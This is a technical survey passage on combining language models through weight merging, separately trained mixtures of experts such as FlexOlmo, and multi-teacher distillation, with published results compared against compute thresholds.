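In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues varied the number of specialists and the size of the base model separately. They took Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion parameters, both plain and instruction-tuned, and fine-tuned each separately on eight kinds of task. They then merged two to eight specialists at a time and expressed the merged model's score on each task as a fraction of the score of that task's specialist.

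Merging worked much better with a good starting model. With plain 8-billion-parameter models, the merged model kept 66 percent of the specialists' performance when it combined two specialists and 39 percent with eight. With instruction-tuned models of the same size, it kept 91 and 86 percent. Larger models generally merged better. For the largest instruction-tuned models, plain averaging did about as well as TIES and the other methods, which agrees with Cohere's experience.

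Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merges. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and code, and fitted a formula for the average loss when k specialists from a base of size N are merged:

L(N, k) = L* + B / N^β + A / (N^γ (k + b))

The first two terms set a floor that depends on the size of the base model. The last term shrinks as the developer adds specialists. If we ignore the small constant b, that term is 80 percent smaller with five specialists than with one, 89 percent smaller with nine, and 98 percent smaller with fifty. In the experiments, most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists.

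The shape follows from averaging. Each task vector has a part that all the specialists share and a part specific to one specialist. Averaging k task vectors leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the variance of the specific part to 1/k of its original value. Near the base model, this variance raises the loss roughly in proportion, so the added loss also falls roughly as 1/k. As k grows, the merged model approaches the base model plus the shared part, and adding more specialists of the same kind changes it less and less.

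This formula shows the loss falling as specialists are added, whereas Yadav and colleagues saw scores drop, but the two studies measured different things. Yadav and colleagues compared the merged model with each specialist in that specialist's own field, where the specialist is hardest to beat. Wang and colleagues averaged over random selections of specialists, and on any given test most of those specialists had been trained on a different subject.

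Wang and colleagues also kept the specialists' training recipe fixed, and note that better or longer-trained specialists could change the floor. But longer training can make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), increasing training from 256 to 2,048 steps raised language specialists' accuracy on their own tasks from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but every merging method produced a model at least 2.4 percent less accurate from the longer-trained specialists. The same happened with image models and with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Cohere saw something similar in mathematics, where the specialists that reasoned best sometimes made the merged model worse.

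### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Developers also average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in a single pretraining run. ByteDance's Seed team tested this on models with up to 200 billion parameters in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaging raised the score of one model with 100 billion parameters from 54.3 to 61.6, and that of another with 13 billion from 31.1 to 36.6.

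Those gains come from a phase in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, stays constant. The weights keep jumping around a good solution, and averaging smooths out the jumps. Developers normally get the same effect by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. The ByteDance team continued one run for 250 billion tokens both ways, once with a constant rate and averaging and once with a falling rate. The averaged model was better early on, but the two were about equal by the end, so averaging had mostly replaced the usual last phase of training.

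Averaging checkpoints from a single training run is now routine. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses an equal average of recent checkpoints as its standard baseline, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model made from a weighted average of the last six. According to the report, the average was consistently stronger than any of the six, so it passes the best-member comparison. But this kind of merging doesn't pool separate compute, because the last checkpoint already contains all the training of the earlier ones.

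### Most of the compute is in the base

Specialists that share a base have a similar overlap. By the usual rule of thumb, a model the size of Command A reaches 10^24 FLOP after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10^25 after 15 trillion. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Twelve specialists trained on that much text would add 8 × 10^22 FLOP in total, less than 1 percent of the EU threshold. (Reinforcement learning can cost considerably more, because the model also has to generate the answers that it learns from.)

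Fifty such specialists, all made from one base that took just under 10^25 FLOP, would take little more than 10^25 FLOP in total, because they share one pretraining run. Counting the base separately for each specialist would give 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4's training compute. A developer who wants to stay under a threshold needs a base that is below it. Merging then adds specialised skills to a sub-threshold model.

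The developer could try to put more of the compute into the specialists by starting from a small base and training each one for a long time. The results on overtraining suggest that this would make the specialists harder to merge, and those that drift far enough from their base may be no easier to average than models that never shared one. Distillation doesn't require specialists to stay close to their base, and the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash used it to combine specialists that share a base.

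It is harder to settle whether merging can raise broad ability as well as combine specialised skills. Yadav and colleagues tested their merged models on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to. The merged models usually beat their base. They improved on the plain 64-billion-parameter model by about 30 percent, which the researchers attribute to that base's poor handling of unfamiliar tasks. The instruction-tuned models improved too, and at 24 billion parameters and above they gained more with each added specialist.

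When Yadav and colleagues merged more than six of these larger specialists, the merged model also beat a single model fine-tuned on all eight kinds of task. This resembles the pooled-compute comparison, but only for fine-tuning, because both models start from the same pretraining. The result is evidence that a merged model can generalise better than its base, though on a narrow set of language tasks, but it doesn't show that merging can make up for a smaller base. Wang and colleagues found that a larger base gave a lower loss for any given number of specialists.

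## FlexOlmo: assembling a mixture of experts from separately trained parts

A mixture of experts, unlike a merge, keeps the specialists' weights apart. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released FlexOlmo to test whether data owners could train experts separately and combine them afterwards.

### A layer with several experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through every layer's full set of weights. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The attention layers stay shared. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, the router multiplies it by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. The layer then computes

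y = Σ g_i(x) M_i(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

where M_i(x) is the output of expert i. The shares g_i come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. Suppose three experts score 2, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The third doesn't run at all, and the first two get shares of e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and 0.27. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so a single sentence may use all the experts.

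Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and the active parameters it uses for any one token. FlexOlmo was built from a dense model with 7 billion parameters, and its published sizes imply that about 2.7 billion of these are in shared layers and 4.3 billion in feed-forward layers. Eight sets of feed-forward layers bring the total to 37 billion parameters, but only four sets run for each token, which leaves 20 billion active. The total determines how much memory the model needs. The active parameters determine how much it computes per token, so the rule of thumb for training compute uses them.

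Developers usually train the router and all the experts together in a single run. A common shortcut, sparse upcycling, copies the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model several times, but still trains the copies jointly in one run until they differ.

### Earlier attempts to train experts apart

In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), Li, Gururangan and colleagues skipped most of the joint run. They trained one small language model on mixed text (the "seed" phase), made eight copies, and trained each copy on text from a different source, such as US court opinions. To predict a token, the system ran all eight models and averaged their probabilities, giving more weight to those that had predicted the preceding text well.

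With 1.3 billion parameters in each of the eight models, the average perplexity over sixteen kinds of text was 14.6. A single 1.3-billion-parameter model given the same total training reached 16.3, a loss about 0.11 higher. The eight models thus passed the pooled-compute comparison, but they needed far more inference compute, and a developer might have spent the pooled compute better on a larger single model. In a bigger experiment that partly addresses the second concern, sixty-four experts with 22.4 billion parameters in total performed about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for 2.5 times as many GPU hours.

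The result depended on how the training data was divided. When Li and colleagues trained the eight models on random samples of the same text instead of on different subjects, perplexity rose to 18.9, which was worse than the single model's. They suspect that models trained this way make the same mistakes. A developer who simply splits one large web corpus into fifty equal parts should expect the same problem.

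A collection of separate models is also awkward to fine-tune. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined such a collection into one mixture of experts. They made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward layers of the copies and the original as the experts, averaged all the other weights, including attention, and added an untrained router. They trained the assembled model on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the data.

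The assembled model averaged 47.9 over several kinds of test, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 7B, 44.5 for a dense model trained further on the same data, and 43.4 for the separate models combined in the older way. An upcycled model trained with slightly more compute scored 47.3. Separate training was therefore at least as good as joint training here, partly because it used less compute per token, so the assembled model's parts processed 533 billion tokens and the upcycled model 252 billion.

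But the last stage still required joint training, which took 23 percent of the compute spent after Llama-2's own training. Freezing the expert layers during that stage made almost no difference to the results. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the experts were already specialized in their subjects, and that the stage mainly trained the router and the averaged attention layers.

### Training beside a frozen anchor

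Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* to remove the joint stage, because that stage requires someone to hold all the data. They had in mind institutions such as hospitals, which can't share their records but could train an expert on them.

The process starts with a public model, which is dense, has 7 billion parameters, and was trained by Ai2 on 1 trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner takes a copy and turns it into a mixture of two experts, both of which begin as copies of the public model's feed-forward layers. One expert, the anchor, stays frozen, as do the attention layers. The owner trains only the other expert and its row of the router on its own text, for 50 billion tokens, so the new expert learns to work alongside the anchor. Because every owner uses the same anchor, experts from different owners work together reasonably well even though they were never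 trained together.

The router also combines separately trained parts, with one row for each expert. Each expert's row starts as the average embedding of 1,000 documents from the owner's data (an embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's content, here produced by a separate model). Training then adjusts that row while the anchor's row stays fixed. To assemble the model, Shi and colleagues stack the rows into one matrix, which requires no further training.

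The fixed anchor row makes the scores comparable. If each owner could change it, a score of 3 from the mathematics run and a score of 3 from the code run might mean quite different things. There is still a gap, because the mathematics run teaches the router to distinguish mathematics from general web text but never from code. To keep experts from taking on text outside their subject, each new expert's score includes a negative constant b_i. The router prefers expert i to the anchor only if

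r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

where r_i and r_pub are the rows for the expert and the anchor. In an optional last step, the developer tunes only the router, on public documents that resemble the private data.

Ai2 simulated the private data with seven datasets of its own: news (158 billion tokens), creative writing (202 billion), educational text (102 billion), code (83 billion), academic papers (59 billion), mathematics (20 billion) and Reddit posts (10 billion). The combined model has eight experts, one for each dataset plus the public model.

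### FlexOlmo against its own members

The full model's results cover 31 tasks in eleven groups, seven of which appear here.

| Tests | Public model | Best of the seven specialists | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General multiple choice | 68.7 | 64.7 (Reddit) | 70.8 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 (educational text) | 60.4 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 35.7 | 45.6 (mathematics) | 46.4 |
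| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 (mathematics) | 48.5 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 |
| Average of all eleven groups | 42.4 | 41.8 (mathematics) | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo's average score of 52.4 is clearly higher than the 42.4 of its best member, the public model. The specialists had lower averages because each lost so much outside its own field. The abstract of *FlexOlmo* reports a 41 percent improvement over the public model, but these averages are only 24 percent apart. The strongest older merging method, a version of Branch-Train-Merge that runs two models at a time, scored 47.6.

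In mathematics, poetry and programming, the specialist still outscores the combined model. Based on the published scores, a perfect switch that sent each group of tests to the member best at it would average 51.8, so FlexOlmo gains only 0.6 points over choosing the right member. Even that gain may be overstated, because the FlexOlmo team tested each specialist without the public expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a follow-up that replaces the full-size specialists with much smaller add-ons, notes this and retests the specialists alongside the public expert.

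### The jointly trained rival

For the pooled-compute comparison, Shi and colleagues used a smaller version with four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. They compared it with an ordinary mixture of experts that started from the same public model and trained on all the data at once. Joint training uses about twice as much compute per token, so at equal compute the joint model trains on about half the data.

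| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert (best single expert) | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with its final stage on public data only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, equal compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, double the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

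At equal compute, FlexOlmo scores 1.5 points higher than the joint model, or 0.4 points higher without router tuning. The test used only 100 questions per subtask, so the smaller margin could easily be chance. When trained on all the data with twice the compute, the joint model scores 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo.

FlexOlmo passes the pooled-compute comparison only for the last stage of training. The public model had already been trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the four experts added at most 200 billion, so at least five-sixths of the training was shared. Nobody trained a larger model from scratch with the whole budget.

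### Data, parameters and routing

A third test can separate the benefit of extra data from other effects. Shi and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint of Ai2's OLMo 2 that had seen 4 trillion tokens. They prepared a public expert from it, trained one expert on mathematics and another on code, each for 50 billion tokens, and combined the three. The released OLMo-2 7B is a dense model trained further from the same checkpoint with about the same additional compute.

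The checkpoint averaged 43.1, OLMo-2 7B 49.8 and the three-expert model 52.8. Of the total gain of 9.7 points, 6.7 therefore came from more training on better-chosen data, which a dense model can use too. The other 3.0 came from added parameters and routing together, at the price of 2.5 times the inference compute. (The two models didn't necessarily see the same mixture of text, so the division is approximate.)

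The effects of parameters and routing are harder to separate, because an extra expert is useless if the router can't send it suitable inputs. The four-expert experiments do show that the additional parameters helped little unless the parts had been trained to work together. Without training beside the frozen anchor, the score drops from 46.7 to 38.8, only 1.9 points above the public model. Removing the negative constants and the embedding-based starting rows lowers the score by 2.3 points, while tuning the router on public documents adds 1.1. Branch-Train-MiX also had four sets of feed-forward layers and experts trained on similar data, but it scored 40.0 when its final joint stage could use only public text.

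### Why the parts need a common start

Unlike in averaging, the order of an expert's hidden units doesn't matter, because each expert in a mixture keeps its own feed-forward weights. But every expert reads from the shared residual stream and adds its output to it. A model trained from different random initial weights will have arranged the stream differently, so its feed-forward layers would read the wrong values and add their output in the wrong places. Copies of one model start with the same arrangement, and FlexOlmo preserves it by freezing the attention layers.

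In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) tried to combine experts that did not all start from the same model. They built four specialists from three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which have the same architecture but were pretrained separately. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best specialist averaged 41.0, while a mixture assembled as in Branch-Train-MiX scored 33.9. Their method reached 44.1. It interpolates the attention weights along an arc instead of a straight line, reorders each expert's hidden units to match those of one chosen model, and then trains the assembled network.

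The fused attention layers and the later training are likelier causes of the improvement than the reordering, because permutation symmetry means that reordering an intact feed-forward layer leaves its output unchanged. Whatever the cause, experts from different pretraining runs can pass the best-member comparison after some joint training, at least for small models with identical architectures. Wang, Peng and Yu did not compare their combined model with a single model trained on the pooled compute, which would have to include the compute for several complete pretraining runs.

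Branch-Train-Merge avoids the problem by combining the models' output probabilities instead of their layers. Without a seed phase, its eight 1.3-billion-parameter models together reached a perplexity of 15.6. That was a point worse than with a seed phase, but better than the single model's 16.3. When Li and colleagues averaged the weights of smaller models trained without a seed phase, perplexity was in the thousands, although all the models had started from the same random weights.

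### Successors in 2026

FlexOlmo combined experts during pretraining. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to post-training with a method called BAR. The researchers started from a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts each went through further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts went through only fine-tuning. Keeping all the shared layers frozen hurt performance, so BAR unfreezes more of them at each stage and averages the resulting versions of these layers at the end. It then trains only the router, on 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

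| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics expert (best single expert) | 39.3 | 55.8 | 22.1 | 75.4 | 42.5 |
| Averaged weights, with further pretraining | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Joint retraining, with further pretraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

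BAR beats its best member by almost 10 points, and the comparison is fairer than FlexOlmo's because each specialist ran together with the anchor. Averaging the weights instead gives a score of only 6.5, or 36.9 without the further pretraining, which fits the pattern that specialists become harder to average the further they move from their base. Joint retraining is still slightly better than BAR overall. BAR's chat score is 10 points below that of the model Morrison and colleagues started with, even though the anchor inside it is unchanged. This conflicts with their description of BAR as adding skills without degrading existing ones.

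Other groups have begun to build on the same design. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish, based its architecture on FlexOlmo.

### What joint training can teach

Training on one subject often helps with another. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained Llama-2 on mathematics, its score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 12.8 to 25.0. In a jointly trained model, the weights that handle code can also learn from mathematical text, whereas a code expert trained separately benefits only from its anchor and its own data.

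The scores are consistent with a loss of this kind. In the four-expert test, the joint model with equal compute scored higher than FlexOlmo in programming (22.2 to 17.3) and on the hard reasoning tasks (48.6 to 47.1), even though it was trained on half as much data. BAR's largest deficit is also in code, where joint retraining scores 9.7 points higher. Differences in the data mixture or the amount of training could explain part of that gap.

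Routing between experts can be learned jointly too. After Branch-Train-MiX's joint stage, the router sent much of the text in school-level word problems to the code expert and the original Llama-2, and relatively little to the mathematics expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that these problems need common sense and simple arithmetic more than advanced mathematics. FlexOlmo's separate runs can't learn this kind of routing, because each contains only one specialist and the anchor. The optional router tuning may produce some of it, but can't change the experts.

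A task such as writing a program to check a mathematical proof would probably reveal the problem more clearly than these benchmarks, most of which test one field at a time. FlexOlmo's gains on MMLU don't rule the problem out, because a model can score well on MMLU if its router picks the right expert for each question.

A developer could reduce the separation by giving every expert some text from the other fields. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) does this for models that it later averages. Each branch trains on a mixture biased towards one objective, because branches trained on a single objective drift into incompatible regions of weight space. However, this makes the branches repeat more of one another's work.

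Joint training also has drawbacks. BAR's safety score is 3.6 points higher than that of joint retraining, and Morrison and colleagues think that late reinforcement learning on mathematics and code erodes safety training when all the training happens in one model.

### How far this is from 10^25 FLOP

All the assembled models with 7-billion-parameter experts are small relative to the compute thresholds. The rule of thumb gives the following estimates, which leave out the extra compute needed to run a frozen anchor during training.

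| Experiment | Shared starting model | Separate training, all experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23, with the joint stage |
| FlexOlmo, eight experts | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^22 |
| FlexOlmo, from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint | 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^23 |

The largest of these totals is nearly 60 times smaller than 10^25 FLOP. The compute used for separate training is a better measure of what the experiments tested, and even in Branch-Train-MiX it is more than 500 times smaller than the threshold. No published test of separately trained experts seems to come near it.

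The balance between the shared and separate parts would also have to change. In FlexOlmo, each expert trained on a twentieth as many tokens as the public model. At that ratio, a public model just under 10^25 FLOP and fifty experts would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, far short of the 5 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 4. To get close, a developer could spend 10^24 FLOP on the anchor and 9 × 10^24 on each of fifty experts. The total would be about 4.5 × 10^26, and no expert would exceed 10^25 even with its anchor's compute included. (Whether a regulator would add the runs together is a separate question.)

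Each expert would then get nine times as much training as its anchor. The closest evidence comes from Branch-Train-Merge, where the combined models still did well when the seed phase used only 10 percent of the compute. Each of the eight experts then got about as much training as the seed. But those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the method combined their probabilities, so their layers never had to fit together. In a FlexOlmo-style mixture, the frozen attention layers would come from a 10^24 FLOP model, however much compute went into the experts. Unfreezing those layers would let the experts learn more, but also diverge from one another.

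## A chess model better than its teachers: when a student can surpass them all

Merging and mixtures of experts build the trained weights of existing models into the new one, so those models must be compatible. Distillation trains a student only on its teachers' outputs, so the teachers can differ in size, design and starting weights. The student takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. But a student that copied its teachers perfectly would also copy their mistakes, so it isn't obvious how a student could surpass the best of them.

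### Soft targets

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its usual form. Its starting point is that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers contain information. Given a picture of a BMW, a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two reflects what the network has learned about which things are alike, which the label "BMW" leaves out.

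A network computes its probabilities q_i from raw scores z_i, called logits, with a softmax that has a temperature T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so the small ones influence training more. With logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "truck" and −2 for "carrot", the probabilities are 98.2, 1.8 and 0.03 percent at T = 1, and 67, 24 and 9 percent at T = 4.

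The teacher's probabilities p_i at the high temperature are the soft targets. The student learns to match them at the same temperature, and usually learns from the true labels as well:

loss = −T² Σ_i p_i(T) log q_i(T) − w log q_correct(1)

The weight w sets how much the true labels count. The factor T² offsets the smaller adjustments that soft targets produce in the student's weights at higher temperatures. With several teachers, p_i is the average of their probabilities. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

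Hinton and colleagues tested this on a slightly outdated version of the speech recogniser behind Android's voice search. The network had 85 million parameters and learned from 2,000 hours of spoken English to identify the sound in each short slice, or frame, of a recording. They trained ten such networks from different random starting weights, averaged their predictions, and distilled the average into one student the same size as a single network.

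| | Frames identified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained normally | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten networks | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One student of the ten | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 86 percent of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy. It also beat the normally trained network, which had the same design and data as the ten teachers and is therefore a fair stand-in for any one of them. Hinton and colleagues did not train a single network with ten times the compute, so the experiment does not show whether pooling the compute would have worked better.

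### Chess games by weak players

The speech student had the true labels to correct its teachers. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens without them. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and nothing in it marked a move as good or bad.

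Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels, the weakest rated about 1550. The models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The model trained on players below 1500 did not surpass 1500.

The two successful models surpassed their teachers only at a low temperature. Temperature determines how often a model picks something other than its most likely answer. At T = 1, it plays each move about as often as it learned to expect that move from its training data. At T = 0.001, the setting that gave the ratings of 1500, it almost always plays its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student at T = 1 can't surpass its best teacher in their simplified setting, where every teacher answers every kind of input equally often. The student reproduces the average of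 the teachers' behaviour, so its expected score is the average of their scores.

Lowering the temperature made a large difference in a few positions and almost none in most. For the model trained on players rated below 1000, Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a move rose by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing sensible moves and losing through occasional blunders. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent.

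### Why a vote can beat every voter

At a low temperature, the model in effect picks its moves by a vote among its teachers. Suppose it learned from three players, A, B and C, who played the following moves in four positions.

| Position | A | B | C | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Blunder | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Blunder | Right |
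| 4 | Blunder | The same blunder | Right | Blunder |

In the first three positions, each player is right twice and the vote is right every time. A student trained on these games gives the right move a probability of two-thirds in each position, so at T = 1 it plays that move as often as its teachers do. At T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, it plays the right move 80 percent of the time, and at T = 0.1 it does so 99.9 percent of the time.

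In position 4, A and B make the same mistake and outvote C. The vote is therefore right in three of the four positions, the same as C alone, and one more position like the fourth would make it worse than C. Lowering the temperature also hurts the student in position 4, where it finds the right move a third of the time at T = 1 but almost always plays A and B's mistake at T = 0.1.

Real mistakes aren't arranged so neatly. If three players each err in a fraction p of positions, independently of one another, their majority vote errs in at most 3p² − 2p³ of positions. For p = 1/3 that is 26 percent. Adding more players lowers it further, but doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share.

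Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of diversity held back the model trained on players rated below 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays somewhat like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety at higher ratings. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because better players would also agree more often if they simply made fewer mistakes.

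A student can surpass its teachers by cancelling out their independent errors, by combining knowledge that different teachers have, or by learning from a signal that no teacher provides, such as a search through possible moves or a check of its answers. The differences matter to a developer with many small models, because a single model can use search and checked answers without any teachers.

### Cancelling errors in language models

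*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the chess study, tested the effect on written facts. It used a world of fictional people and places, so that the student couldn't know anything about it in advance, and simulated experts who wrote about it. Each expert got a fixed share of the facts right and replaced the rest with plausible falsehoods. When 100 experts each had only 20 percent of the facts right, a small language model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, and here the wrong answers were scattered at random.

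Language models that learned from much the same web text are unlikely to scatter their errors so evenly. This problem also affects systems such as Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models answer together. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran a test with real text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They assumed unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, and trained models with 300 million parameters on those tokens many times over. They averaged the logits of eight models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the text. The eight generated new text, and a 300-million-parameter student trained from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original.

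| Trained on the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Single model of unlimited size (estimate) | 3.43 |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters | 3.32 |
| One student of the eight | 3.36 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters (estimate) | 3.27 |

The student is better than the best single model of its size and keeps most of the ensemble's advantage. It is also better than the estimate for a single model of any size, so eight teachers and a student pass the pooled-compute comparison in this setting. There is so little text that a larger model soon has nothing more to learn from it. Separately trained models learn somewhat different patterns from the same text, and Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a single network tends to stop at the first pattern that is good enough.

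A single teacher can provide some of this gain. In self-distillation, a model teaches a fresh student of the same size and design. Kim and colleagues used this method to lower the loss to about 3.43, achieving two-thirds of the improvement that eight teachers gave. One explanation is that the new student starts from different random weights, learns patterns of its own, and adds them to the teacher's. The student also had to train on the original text, because models trained only on generated text can get steadily worse.

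*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) supports the last step by proving that one student can keep the error guarantee of a majority vote after training on the vote's worked solutions to new questions, without being given the correct answers. In that theory, the number of voters has to grow with the length of the reasoning, so replacing them with one student saves the most computation on problems that need long reasoning.

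### Pooling what different teachers know

Abreu and colleagues also gave their simulated experts specialities. They divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and let each expert know only 1 or 10 percent of the whole. With enough experts, the student answered nearly every question correctly, provided that the experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew. For two experts a and b, a student that imitates the mixture can surpass both only if

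E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answer to question x, g is the chance that the answer in the training data came from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, the expert who knows more about a subject has to supply more of the text about it. That is hard to guarantee for text from the web, but a developer can arrange it by sending mathematics questions to a mathematics teacher and code to a code teacher. On-policy distillation from specialists, as in DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, pools knowledge in this way.

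Questions that no single teacher can answer are harder. For example, finding out where a song's composer was born may take one expert's knowledge of the song and another's knowledge of the composer. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model until it knew almost all the individual facts, and added 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. The model scored 34 percent on questions that needed more than one expert's knowledge, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60 percent.

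The main worry about FlexOlmo was that its experts, which learn in separate weights, would miss how knowledge of one field can help in understanding another. A distilled student learns everything in the same weights, which removes that obstacle. But the results on two-step questions show that it may still fail to combine two facts it knows unless its training includes many examples of such combinations or it reasons in writing.

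### Learning something no teacher knew

A vote among chess players can't find a move that none of them would play. Zhang and colleagues write that their model removes errors but gives no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond the reach of human experts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, got much further and overtook the strongest engines of its day. It played against itself and learned from the results which moves worked, regardless of what human players believed.

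Language models can get a similar signal from questions with known answers. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took a finished model, made 5,000 copies with small random changes to the weights, and tested every copy on training questions. They kept the best fifty and combined their answers by voting. To turn the fifty back into one model, they used them to generate 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions, kept the questions that the models usually got wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on the solutions to those questions. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

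| | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 79.8 |
| Vote of fifty copies | 76.4 | 87.1 |
| One student of the fifty | 74.9 | 84.3 |

The smaller student kept 91 percent of the gain from voting, and the larger one kept 62 percent. Distillation added about 2 percent to the compute used to find the copies. So distilling fifty teachers into one model takes little extra compute, at least when the teachers are near-identical copies of it.

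This result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because much of the gain came from the format of the answers. In a separate breakdown for the larger model's vote, 19 percent of all test questions became correct because the answer now had the required format, and 12 percent because the answer itself had changed. The published comparison is also only between the student and the original model, so it doesn't show whether the student outperforms the best of the fifty copies.

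The fifty copies share one pretraining run, and random noise can't have added any information. The new information came from the known answers, which Gan and Isola used to choose among the copies. Reinforcement learning uses the same information to train a single model. At equal training compute, the copies' vote mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, but it used fifty answers per question instead of one. Voting over several answers also improved the results of models trained by reinforcement learning. Using known answers is therefore one of the efficiency gains any developer can make under a threshold, whether or not it combines models.

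### When the teacher's training counts

Teachers cost compute, and the pooled-compute comparison includes it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured at Apple whether distillation is worth it. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss. If N stands for parameters, D for tokens, S for the student and T for the teacher, the total cost is roughly

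6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The compute budget can include the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. When it had to cover all three, the student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained the ordinary way with the whole budget. Fixing the model size also favors distillation, because a developer with that budget could have trained a larger model.

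Distillation outperformed ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training did as well. That amount was higher for larger students.

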